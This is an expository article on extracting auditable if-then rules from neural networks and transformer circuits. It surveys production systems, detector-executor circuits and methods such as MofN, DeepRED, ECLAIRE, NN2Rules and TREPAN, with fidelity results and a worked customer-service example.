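# Extracting Auditable Condition-Action Rules from Transformer Circuits

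## What condition-action rules and detector-executor circuits are

Rule extraction describes a trained neural network as a set of written "if this, then that" statements. A network's behaviour comes from a large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. No programmer writes the instructions, and a person learns very little by looking at the weights. Written rules give people something they can read, dispute and apply by hand. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first extraction method to 1988 and reviews 89 papers on the subject. Most of the methods suit small networks with few layers.

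Researchers tend to study transformers, the large networks behind current language models, by looking for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that together carry out one behaviour. In some circuits, one part responds to a pattern in the input, and the other changes the output when that pattern is present. These parts resemble the two halves of an if-then rule, which raises the practical question of whether an auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge a model without having built it, could work from the rule instead of the circuit.

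### Rules and production systems

A condition-action rule is a statement that when a stated condition holds, a stated effect follows. Computer scientists also call it a production, and they call a program made of such rules a production system. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, trace the idea to the logician Emil Post, who in 1943 described logical systems as rules for turning one string of symbols into another. A rule of the form XYZ → XWZ permits anyone who holds the string XYZ to put W in the place of Y. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later carried productions over from strings to human problem solving. Their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* contains a production system for a thermostat, with four rules:

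1. If the temperature is above 70° and below 72°, stop.
2. If the temperature is below 32°, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
3. If the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
4. If the temperature is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

At 20° with the furnace off, the conditions of rules 2 and 3 both hold. The rules alone don't determine whether the system calls for repairs, lights the furnace or does both, so a production system also needs a policy for choosing. The simplest policy is a fixed order of priority, which the mathematician Andrey Markov added to string rewriting in 1954.

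*Rules in Production Systems* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) describes how production systems generally work. A working memory holds the current facts. The system finds every rule whose conditions match those facts, chooses which of the matching rules to fire, and carries out their actions, which change the memory. It repeats this cycle until no rule fires. Choosing among the matching rules is called conflict resolution. Methods include following a fixed order, preferring the rule that matches the newest fact, and preferring a more specific rule over a more general one.

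When more specific rules take priority, a rule that concludes that a penguin cannot fly acts as an exception to a rule that concludes that a bird can fly. Brachman and Levesque's notation also allows a negated condition, which holds only when nothing in working memory matches it, so a single rule can read "if it is a bird and not a penguin, it can fly". This rule gives the same conclusion about flight as the pair, but it also states the exception. Someone who reads only the first rule of the pair would wrongly conclude that penguins can fly. A full statement of a rule therefore includes its condition, its action, its exceptions and its place in the order of firing.

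Brachman and Levesque describe two production systems, MYCIN, a Stanford system that used about 500 rules to recognise some 100 causes of bacterial infection, and XCON, which used nearly 10,000 rules to configure computers. Supporters claimed transparency as one advantage of such systems, since a program could restate its rules in English to explain what it had done. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, is more sceptical, arguing that a badly organised rule base with perhaps hundreds of premises per rule explains nothing to anyone.

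### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Sumers and colleagues suggest viewing such a model as a probabilistic production system, in which a prompt X becomes X followed by Y, with some probability for each Y. So the action in a rule about a language model is usually a change in probability, such as "raise the chance of *English*", whereas a thermostat's rule switches something on.

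Inside the model, each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer adds something to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the model computes its probabilities from the sum after the last layer. The residual stream acts roughly as a working memory, because one component can leave a signal in it that a later component responds to. The similarity is close enough that Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues were able to compile production systems into a type of transformer in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024).

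Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head brings information from earlier positions to the current one. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write the output of a head at position *t* as

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j)}$$

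where $x_i$ is the vector at position *i*. The numbers $a_{t,i}$ are positive and add up to one. They determine where the head looks, and they depend on the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The value matrix, $W_V$, determines what the head copies from there. Because the matrices are separate, a head can attend strongly to a token and pass on almost nothing from it, or pass on something that makes a given output less likely.

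The other kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and applies a non-linear function to it. The neuron then scales a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. So even a single neuron is a small if-then device, whose incoming weights determine what activates it and whose outgoing weights determine what it adds.

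Extraction would be fairly simple if every neuron answered to one recognisable pattern. Many do not. A network can store more features than it has neurons, a feature being a direction in its activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept or pattern. Each neuron then takes part in several features at once, a condition known as superposition. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

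$$x_i = \sum_{j} f_j(x_i)\, d_j + \text{error}$$

The vector $d_j$ is the direction of feature *j*, and $f_j(x_i)$ is how strongly that feature is present, which is never negative and mostly zero. The error term is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. A rule written in terms of features omits the error term, but the model still computes with it.

### The detector and the executor

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats a model as a graph, with features as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and defines a circuit as the part of the graph that implements a particular behaviour. Later studies often take whole attention heads as the nodes. To test whether a behaviour depends on a component, researchers ablate the component, either by removing it or by fixing its activity at zero or at its average, and see how the output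 changes.

A detector-executor circuit has two parts. The detector's activity indicates that a pattern is present in the input, and the executor changes the output when the detector is active. The term is descriptive and does not appear to be established. Researchers more often name a circuit after its task and its components after their functions, as with the induction circuit, which continues sequences that have occurred before.

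The induction circuit consists of two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" later appears again. The first head, the previous-token head, has already recorded at the position of "urs" that "D" came just before it. At the second "D", the induction head uses this information to attend to "urs" and copy it forward, which makes "urs" the likely next token. The circuit can be written as the rule "if the current token A occurred earlier and B followed it, raise the probability of B", where the variables A and B can stand for any pair of tokens.

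The detector consists of the first head and the induction head's query and key matrices, which complete the detection by finding the match. Only the induction head's value side, which does the copying, is the executor.

Friedman and colleagues make that division explicit with two scores. For a feature *q* at the current position and a feature *k* at an earlier one, the attention score, $d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$, measures how strongly the head attends from *q* to *k*. For *k* and an output feature *u*, the value score, $d_k^\top W_V^\top u$, measures how much *k* promotes *u* once the head attends to it. If both scores are high, the result is what they call a skip-gram rule, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". A high attention score with a negative value score gives an absence rule, such as one that makes "English" less likely after "[Montreal] … speaks".

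Montreal is a Canadian city, so the absence rule is an exception to the skip-gram rule, much as the penguin rule is an exception to the bird rule. A production system would choose one rule and discard the other, but in a transformer both rules contribute to the same sum, and the outcome depends on the sizes of their contributions. A text that names Montreal once and Toronto three times might produce either outcome, and Friedman and colleagues found a few features that depend on such counts. Rules still fire partly in order, since earlier layers finish before later ones begin, but everything within a layer acts at once.

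An invented example shows what a finished rule could look like. A shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and an analyst has found a circuit that affects how replies begin:

```
IF      the customer's message contains "refund"
AND     the model is about to write the first word of its reply
THEN    raise the probability of "Sorry"
UNLESS  the message also contains "thank"
TESTED  on 1,000 English messages, none longer than 200 words
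```

The detector might be a feature that activates on the word "refund", and the executor an attention head that carries the signal to the start of the reply and adds a vector that makes "Sorry" more likely. The exception would be a second feature that makes "Sorry" less likely. If the analyst is right about this circuit, ablating the detector should make "Sorry" less common in replies to refund messages and leave other replies unchanged.

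### How to classify and judge extraction methods

The vocabulary for comparing extraction methods comes largely from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). The paper mainly distinguishes methods by how much of the network's internals they use.

Decompositional methods take each hidden and output unit separately, work out from its weights and threshold which inputs switch it on, and write a rule for that unit alone. They then merge these rules into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and build rules only from its outputs on chosen inputs. Eclectic methods examine the internal units but write rules that link inputs directly to outputs. For the shop's model, a decompositional analyst would read the weights that lead into the refund feature and out of the attention head. A pedagogical analyst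 would send in thousands of messages with and without the word "refund" and fit a rule to the replies. An eclectic analyst might use the feature's activity to find candidate words, then write a rule that mentions only words and replies.

Extracting rules from circuits is decompositional by this standard. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume each unit's activity is discrete after training, in the simplest case on or off. This assumption does not hold for transformer features, which vary continuously, so whoever writes the condition must also choose a threshold. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the scheme to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

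The 1995 survey also proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer on new cases. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network. Consistency is whether rules extracted after different training runs classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand the rules, though in practice researchers measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

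Fidelity matters most to an auditor, who wants to know what the model does, mistakes included. For a rule set *R*, a network *N* and a set of test inputs *D*, it is

$$\text{fidelity}(R, N; D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[R(x) = N(x)]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the rules and the network agree on input *x* and 0 if they do not. Putting the correct answer in place of *N(x)* turns the formula into accuracy, and the two measures can conflict. If the shop's model wrongly apologises to people who only ask what the refund policy is, a faithful rule has to reproduce the error.

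The formula doesn't specify what counts as the same output or how to choose *D*. A language model produces a probability distribution over tokens, so an analyst may compare the most likely tokens or check only whether some feature is active. The choice of *D* matters when the behaviour is rare. If two messages in a hundred mention a refund and the model says "Sorry" only in reply to those, a rule that never predicts "Sorry" still reaches a fidelity of 98%. Diederich describes a faithful rule set as one that captures all of the information in the network, which is a much stronger requirement than agreement on a sample.

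### What an auditor needs from a rule

Diederich points out that extraction algorithms do not prove that a system behaves according to a specification. He considers them about halfway to verification, because they produce rules that a person can compare with the specification. Whether that comparison is worth making depends on the form of the rules.

The rule must give a definite answer when applied to new inputs. "This feature has to do with apologies" fails this test because two people could apply it to the same message and disagree. Friedman and colleagues' skip-gram rules pass because a program can check them on any text. They predict that an output feature is active if a listed query feature is active at the current token, a matching key feature is active at that token or an earlier one, and both scores for the pair are positive.

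The rule must also include its exceptions, which are easy to miss. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts share. That collection will not include texts in which something suppressed the feature. Friedman and colleagues make this point about absence rules, and it is a good reason to derive exceptions from the weights, where a negative value score is visible even if no example has turned up.

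Finally, the rule needs a record of the inputs used to test it, because its fidelity score applies only to those inputs. Friedman and colleagues worked on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with web text in sequences of 64 tokens. For each feature, they took the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 that did not activate it, and kept half of these for evaluation. From this description, an auditor can tell that the test provides little evidence about long documents and leaves out most passages that activate a feature only weakly, where a threshold is most likely to be wrong.

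## Reading rules from a network's weights

Friedman and colleagues' use of the weights to find exceptions belongs to an older line of work, which tried to derive whole rules from them. It began with networks far simpler than transformers. Each unit added up its weighted inputs, compared the total with a threshold, and turned the difference into an activity between 0 and 1:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-s\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j - \theta_i\right)\right)}$$

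Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link from unit *j* to unit *i*, $\theta_i$ is the threshold, and *s* sets how steeply the activity rises around the threshold. The activity is near 1 when the total is well above the threshold and near 0 when it is well below.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) make two assumptions that let a person read a network's units as logical rules. The first is that every unit is either fully on or fully off, so each link carries its whole weight or nothing. The second is that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly unchanged, so a name given to it before training still fits. Under the first assumption, extracting rules means searching for the combinations of inputs that switch each unit on.

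### Subset search

Suppose the shop's model contained a unit of this kind with four inputs, one for each of the words "refund" (A), "return" (B), "broken" (C) and "order" (D). Each input is on when a customer's message contains its word. The weights are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2, and the threshold is 3.0.

A subset search tries single inputs first, and none of them reaches 3.0. It then tries pairs. A and B give 4.1, A and C give 4.0, and B and C give 3.9, while no pair that includes D gets beyond 2.3. All four triples and the full set also pass, but each of them contains a pair that already does, so the search discards them as redundant. Three rules remain:

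```
IF A AND B THEN the unit is on
IF A AND C THEN the unit is on
IF B AND C THEN the unit is on
```

Inputs with negative weights produce exceptions. If the unit has a fifth input, the word "thank" (E), with a weight of −2.0, A and B together reach only 2.1 when E is present, so their rule becomes "if A and B and not E". A, B and C together reach 4.0 even with E present, which adds the rule "if A and B and C", with no exception. Towell and Shavlik's version of the search, SUBSET, first finds sets of positive inputs that pass the threshold, then looks for the smallest sets of negative inputs that would bring each set's total back below it.

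The problem is the number of sets, which can reach $2^n$ for a unit with *n* on-off inputs, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note. Each extra input therefore doubles the work. Four inputs give 16 sets, and twenty give more than a million. One of Towell and Shavlik's networks had 228 input units, and a unit connected to all of them would have about $4 \times 10^{68}$ sets.

A good search can skip most of these sets, but the list of rules may still be very long. If a unit switches on when any 5 of its 10 equally weighted inputs are active, the list has 252 conjunctions, none of them redundant. For any 10 of 20 inputs, it has 184,756. A better search can't shorten the list as long as the rules are plain conjunctions.

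Early researchers therefore limited the search. In 1988 Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule, and by Towell and Shavlik's account they still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. That cap also excludes any rule that needs more than four conditions. SUBSET instead limits how many sets it collects for each unit, and other methods consider only combinations that occur in the data, so they too leave out some of what the weights contain.

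### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's lists often spelled out a single idea many times over: at least *M* of these *N* inputs must be on. Inputs with roughly equal weights are interchangeable, so only the number that are on matters. Their algorithm, MofN, looks for these groups directly. On the unit with four inputs it works like this:

1. **Cluster.** Join the closest weights into groups until no two groups lie within 0.25 of each other. A, B and C form one group, and D stands alone.
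2. **Average.** Give every member of a group the group's average weight. A, B and C each get 2.0, and D keeps 0.2.
3. **Drop.** Remove groups that can't change the outcome. The large group can contribute 0, 2.0, 4.0 or 6.0, and adding 0.2 never carries any of these totals across 3.0, so D goes.
4. **Refit.** Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, because averaging and dropping may have changed when units switch on. Here 3.0 still works.
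5. **Write.** Turn what is left into a rule: the unit is on if 2.0 times the number of A, B and C present exceeds 3.0.
6. **Simplify.** Remove the numbers where possible, which gives "at least 2 of A, B, C".

One line replaces three conjunctions. In general, an M-of-N rule replaces $\binom{N}{M}$ conjunctions, so a 5-of-10 rule replaces the 252 above. The form also covers ordinary conjunctions (*M* = *N*) and lists of alternatives (*M* = 1). Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links to a unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

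If D had a weight of 1.2, D and any one of the others would reach 3.2, and the unit would need another rule, "D and at least 1 of A, B, C". When replacing the weighted sum would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the sum, and the reader has to do the arithmetic.

Averaging can also introduce errors that refitting cannot repair. If the threshold in the example were raised to 3.95, the original unit would switch on for A and B (4.1) and for A and C (4.0) but not for B and C (3.9). After averaging, all three pairs sum to 4.0, so no threshold can separate the first two from the third.

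The dropping step is the riskiest for an auditor. MofN applies an empirical test as well as the arithmetic one. It runs the training examples through the network, sets each group's contribution to zero, and removes the group if the unit's state never changes. This test drops any exception that no training example triggers, even though the exception remains in the weights.

### The DNA tests

Towell and Shavlik tested both algorithms on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene, in a set of 106 sequences, half of which contained one. The second, which used 1,000 sequences, was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein.

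KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) built each network from rules in the biological literature instead of starting with a random network. The rules for promoters required "contact" and "conformation", and contact required matching bases in two regions called minus 35 and minus 10. KBANN made a unit for each term and added links with large weights wherever a rule stated a dependency. It also added many links with small weights, so that training could bring in conditions the biologists had missed. The rules classified poorly by themselves. The promoter rules rejected every promoter, which gave an accuracy of 50%, and the splice-junction rules reached 61%.

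For promoters, the rules MofN extracted from trained networks were about as accurate on unseen sequences as the networks themselves, with no statistically significant difference. They were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules and the rules from three programs that learn without a neural network. For splice junctions, MofN's rules again matched the networks' accuracy, but so did the rules from two of those three programs, so extracting rules from a network brought no clear gain in accuracy over learning them directly.

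Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity only on the training examples. MofN's rules matched the network's answer on 99% of the promoter examples and 93% of the splice-junction examples, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. But where the network's answer was wrong, MofN's rules matched it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions.

Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes weak links that had fitted noise in the training data, which would explain why the rules sometimes classified new cases better than the network did. This helps someone who wants a good classifier, but the rules can leave out mistakes that the network in use still makes and that an auditor needs to know about.

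MofN's rule sets were much shorter than SUBSET's. SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, while MofN produced nine from a promoter network with about 3,000 links. Under one of the nine, the minus-10 region matches if at least two of three listed bases are in place and none of three others is. Five of the nine still contain weighted sums, however, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". The conformation rules had disappeared from the set, and other learning programs also dropped or rarely used them, which suggests that they mattered less than biologists had supposed.

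The nine rules are readable partly because they contain terms such as "minus 35", which exist only because KBANN supplied them. Saito and Nakano had no names for their hidden units, so their rules went directly from inputs to outputs. Starting a network from rules also helps with clustering, because its weights tend to be in loose groups after training. Towell and Shavlik write in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier and shorter account of the method, that "randomly-configured networks violate its assumptions".

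Bad starting rules can also hinder learning. Towell and Shavlik corrupted the starting rules in 15 ways for an artificial task, recognising examples with exactly two of six attributes. With seven of the 15 corrupted rule sets, the network could not learn even its training examples. Language models start from random weights, so anyone extracting rules from one has to find names for its units after training.

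### Deeper networks

When a network has several hidden layers, extraction has to join the rules for one layer to the rules for the next. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended an existing method for a single hidden layer to any number of them. It works backwards from the output using decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests that end in a class. The first tree predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer, and each path through it is a rule, such as "if $h_2$ > 0.5 and $h_1$ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". Each test in that rule, such as whether $h_2$ exceeds 0.5, becomes the target of a new tree that predicts its result from the layer below. When the trees reach the inputs, DeepRED replaces every test on a hidden unit with the rules that predict it, layer by layer, until only inputs and outputs remain.

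Because the trees learn their own cut-off points, units no longer need to be fully on or off. But the trees learn from unit activities recorded on sample inputs, so the rules depend on those samples as well as on the weights.

Zilke and colleagues made 141 runs on five networks, and 65 of them hit a limit of about 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours of running time. The hardest case was a network that distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits. It had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Four of its 21 runs finished, and all four needed a preliminary step that discarded less important inputs.

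DeepRED did best on a network built by hand to report whether an odd number of its eight inputs were on. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that were right in every case, while a decision tree trained only on the network's answers never did better than chance. DeepRED's rule set had 128 rules with eight conditions each, and no list of plain conjunctions over the inputs can be shorter. A layered description needs only 14 rules, with two rules for each of seven steps that compare two values. DeepRED's final merging step removes the intermediate terms that such a description requires.

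Merging also uses up the memory. If a rule has three conditions and ten rules predict each of them, substitution produces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, and the next layer down multiplies them again. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this multiplication by replacing a rule's whole condition at once. Its algorithm, ECLAIRE, first fits rules that predict the network's answer from each hidden layer separately. For each of these rules, it finds the samples on which the complete condition holds, then fits new rules that predict directly from the inputs whether it holds. The rule counts then add instead of multiplying. With the tree-learning program used in the paper, the running time grows in proportion to $d N^3 m$ for *d* hidden layers, *N* samples and at most *m* units per layer, while DeepRED's grows exponentially.

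They compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a black-box baseline, which fits rules to the network's answers and ignores its hidden layers. Each cell gives the fidelity and the average number of rules:

| Task | DeepRED (improved) | ECLAIRE | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic XOR, 2 of 10 inputs matter | 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.4%, 87 | 53.0%, 1 |
| Breast cancer, tumour subtype | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 | 93.0%, 22 |
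| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.3%, 13 |
| Particle physics, 19,020 samples | 81.0%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 | 85.4%, 58 |
| Particle physics, 130,065 samples | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 94.1%, 151 |
| Recognising 26 letters | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.3%, 468 |

ECLAIRE matches or beats DeepRED on every task, usually with far fewer rules. But it gains at most two percentage points over the black-box baseline on the cancer and physics tasks, while using two to ten times as many rules, and it does worse than the baseline on the letters task. The hidden layers make a large difference only on the synthetic task, whose pattern is hard for decision trees to learn.

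Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that ECLAIRE's rule sets grow with the amount of data and the size of the model. Using half of the training data roughly halved the number of rules and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point. Many of the rules therefore probably contributed little.

ECLAIRE gains speed by leaving out the connections between layers. Its final rules map inputs to outputs without describing how one hidden layer produces the next. This omission matters to an auditor who wants to check a circuit, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a faithful summary.

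### Perfect fidelity and long lists

Lal and Mithal (2022) instead accepted longer rule sets in *NN2Rules* so that the rules would agree exactly with the network. Their method applies to networks whose inputs are categories, such as colour or size. The hidden units can be rectified linear units, which output their weighted total if it is positive and zero otherwise. These units can output more than two values, but the inputs divide into regions within which each unit's output is a plain sum.

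Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a small network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. One of its units simplifies to

$$n_1 = \max(0,\; 3 \cdot \text{red} + \text{medium} + \text{big} - 3)$$

where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. For a yellow tomato the unit always gives 0. For a red one it gives 1 if the tomato is medium or big, and 0 if it is small. NN2Rules writes down a region and a sum for every unit, combines them layer by layer from the inputs forward, and ends with the regions where the output is positive. In this example they are "red and medium" and "red and big".

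The rules agree with the network on every possible input, so their fidelity is 100% by construction. Lal and Mithal tested the method on networks with hidden layers of only six and three units. They also tried a shortened list, which kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example:

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity where the network is wrong, short list |
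|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Nine hidden units gave as many as 12,802 rules. The training data for the income task contained only 1,793 distinct positive cases, so a list of those cases would be about a seventh as long, although it would not cover new cases. The rule list is long partly because NN2Rules processes the input features in a fixed order, which speeds it up but splits some rules into several narrower ones.

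Shortening the list did little harm on the income data, where 4% of the rules captured nearly everything. On the car data, the list reproduced only about half of the network's errors after 19 of its 182 rules were removed. That result rests on few examples, because the network was right in 96% of the car cases, but it fits the pattern in Towell and Shavlik's results. A rule that no training example uses can still determine the output for an unfamiliar input, and overall fidelity can be high even when such rules are missing.

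### Which layers give compact rules

A single score for a whole network does not show which layers are hard to describe with rules. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) looked for M-of-N rules in each layer separately. Convolutional networks classify images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. The networks in the main experiment classified handwritten digits. They had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units, and a final softmax layer, which turns those 128 activities into a probability for each digit.

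For each unit they wanted to explain, they chose the cut-off that carried the most information about the network's answer, and then a cut-off for each of its inputs. They sorted the inputs by the size of their weights and tried every rule of the form "at least *M* of the first *N*". This takes a number of attempts proportional to the square of the number of inputs, where a full search would take exponentially many. The best rule *R* is the one with the lowest value of

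$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R)$$

where *E* is the share of test cases in which the rule and the unit disagree. *C* measures the rule's length when someone writes it out as plain conjunctions, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. Raising β buys shorter rules at the cost of more errors. For one unit in the first layer of a network trained on pictures of clothes, the best rule went from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 to a single condition as β rose, and the error increased about fivefold.

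The final layer gave compact rules. With β at 0.1, rules for the digit network agreed with it in 98.7% of cases at a complexity of 0.06. Rules for a network trained on clothes and another trained on faces reached 98.8% and 99.9% agreement at similar or lower complexity. Often three of the 128 units were enough for more than 99% agreement. But these rules describe hidden units, so an auditor still has to find out what those units respond to.

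The inner layers were much worse, and the layer of 128 units was worst in the two networks trained in the ordinary way. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because its units have many inputs that are each too weak to belong in a rule but that together change the outcome. In the shop example, D was safe to drop because its weight of 0.2 could never close the gap between 2.0 and the threshold of 3.0. But a hundred dropped inputs with weights of 0.02 could together add 2.0, enough to switch the unit on when only one of A, B and C is present.

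Odense and d'Avila Garcez's search might have missed better rules. On small networks, they compared it with a method that finds the best possible rules under set limits, and their rules came within a few percentage points of the best ones at similar complexity. That method ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units, so they couldn't repeat the comparison on the large networks. They tentatively conclude that extracting rules from hidden layers may be impractical in general. Their test was also lenient, because they gave each layer's rules the true activities of the layer below. In a chain of rules from image to answer, errors in one layer would carry into the next.

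Networks whose units' output levels off when their total input is high also gave simpler rules in the early layers than networks of rectified linear units, at about the same error. If such choices affect how well extraction works, it makes sense to change the network as well as the algorithm. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrained deep networks to make extraction easier in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*.

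### How this applies to circuits

None of these experiments involved a transformer, and most of the networks had hidden layers of 128 units or fewer, but the causes of failure are specific enough to compare with what a circuit contains. The rule lists grew very long when many of a unit's inputs mattered and when the algorithm rewrote several layers of rules in terms of raw inputs. A circuit is a small part of a network, which limits the number of components, and an auditor does not have to merge its layers. One rule can use the condition "if the refund feature is active" while a second rule defines when that feature is active, as MofN's rules did with "minus 35".

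Reading rules from weights only works if the intermediate terms have reliable names. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that decompositional methods assume each hidden unit is a meaningful concept, which superposition undermines. They think the right terms may be patterns across groups of units. Circuit researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns. If the resulting features are good enough, these researchers have an answer to the objection that Towell and Shavlik lacked.

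The weak inputs are harder to deal with, because the parts of the network outside a circuit may together have a large effect. An auditor can at least ask for the check that MofN applies to D, which tests whether everything left out of the rule could together contribute enough to cross the threshold. If it could, the rule may still hold on most inputs, but the weights alone don't prove it.

Rules are harder to read from attention heads than from the units of older networks. Each of those units has fixed weights and a fixed threshold, so the same inputs always switch it on. An attention head's candidate conditions are pairs of features, and a dictionary of 10,000 features gives 100 million pairs. The head's attention weights also always add up to one, so a match that dominates a short message may count for little in a long one. A rule with a fixed cut-off would therefore have to specify the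 message lengths for which it holds.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that the methods best suited to deep networks ignore the internals and fit rules to the network's outputs, since these methods make no assumptions about architecture or training. They add that such rules are approximations and may not describe the network's behaviour completely or accurately. ECLAIRE's narrow lead over its black-box baseline supports their preference for these methods, but only as far as prediction is concerned.

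## Learning rules by querying the network

Pedagogical extraction, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues prefer for deep networks, lets an analyst go beyond the examples in a data set. The network will classify any input, including one the analyst has made up, so the analyst can keep adding cases where the rules are still uncertain. An outside auditor who can only send text to a company's model and read the replies has to work this way.

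### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. This algorithm describes a network with a decision tree. It uses the network as an oracle, meaning it can have the network label any case.

Tree learners such as C4.5 divide the training examples at every test, so tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few examples. After four even splits, 400 examples leave 25 at each node. TREPAN generates more inputs for these nodes. It treats the tests on the path to a node as constraints, draws a value for every feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to those constraints, and runs the network on the result. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 real and generated examples to choose each split.

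For the shop's model, an analyst could describe each message with several hundred yes-or-no features, one per word, and record whether the reply begins with "Sorry". At a node for messages that contain "refund" but not "thank", TREPAN would fix those two features and vary the rest.

C4.5 finishes one branch before it starts the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the largest possible gain in fidelity, using the priority

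$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity covers only those inputs. If 60% of messages reach a node and the tree matches the network on 95% of them, the priority is 0.03. A node that only 10% of messages reach, but where the tree matches the network on only 60%, has a priority of 0.04 and goes first.

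Each split is an M-of-N test, the same form that MofN extracts from a network's weights. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then adds conditions one at a time as long as the split improves. Each addition either keeps the threshold (2 of {a, b} becomes 2 of {a, b, c}) or raises it by one (2 of {a, b, c} becomes 3 of {a, b, c, d}).

A node becomes a leaf when nearly all the inputs that reach it get the same answer. TREPAN keeps generating inputs until there is less than a δ probability that the most common class makes up less than 1 − ε of the inputs reaching the node. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. They also limited every tree to 15 internal nodes to keep it readable.

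They tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units, using four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and telling the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 members). Nodes in the table are internal nodes, averaged over several runs:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
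|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also more accurate than the trees from ID2-of-3, which learns M-of-N trees directly from the data. Node counts somewhat understate the size of TREPAN's trees, because an M-of-N test can list many conditions. TREPAN's trees contained far fewer conditions than C4.5's for protein coding (36 against 155) but about twice as many for promoters (24 against 11).

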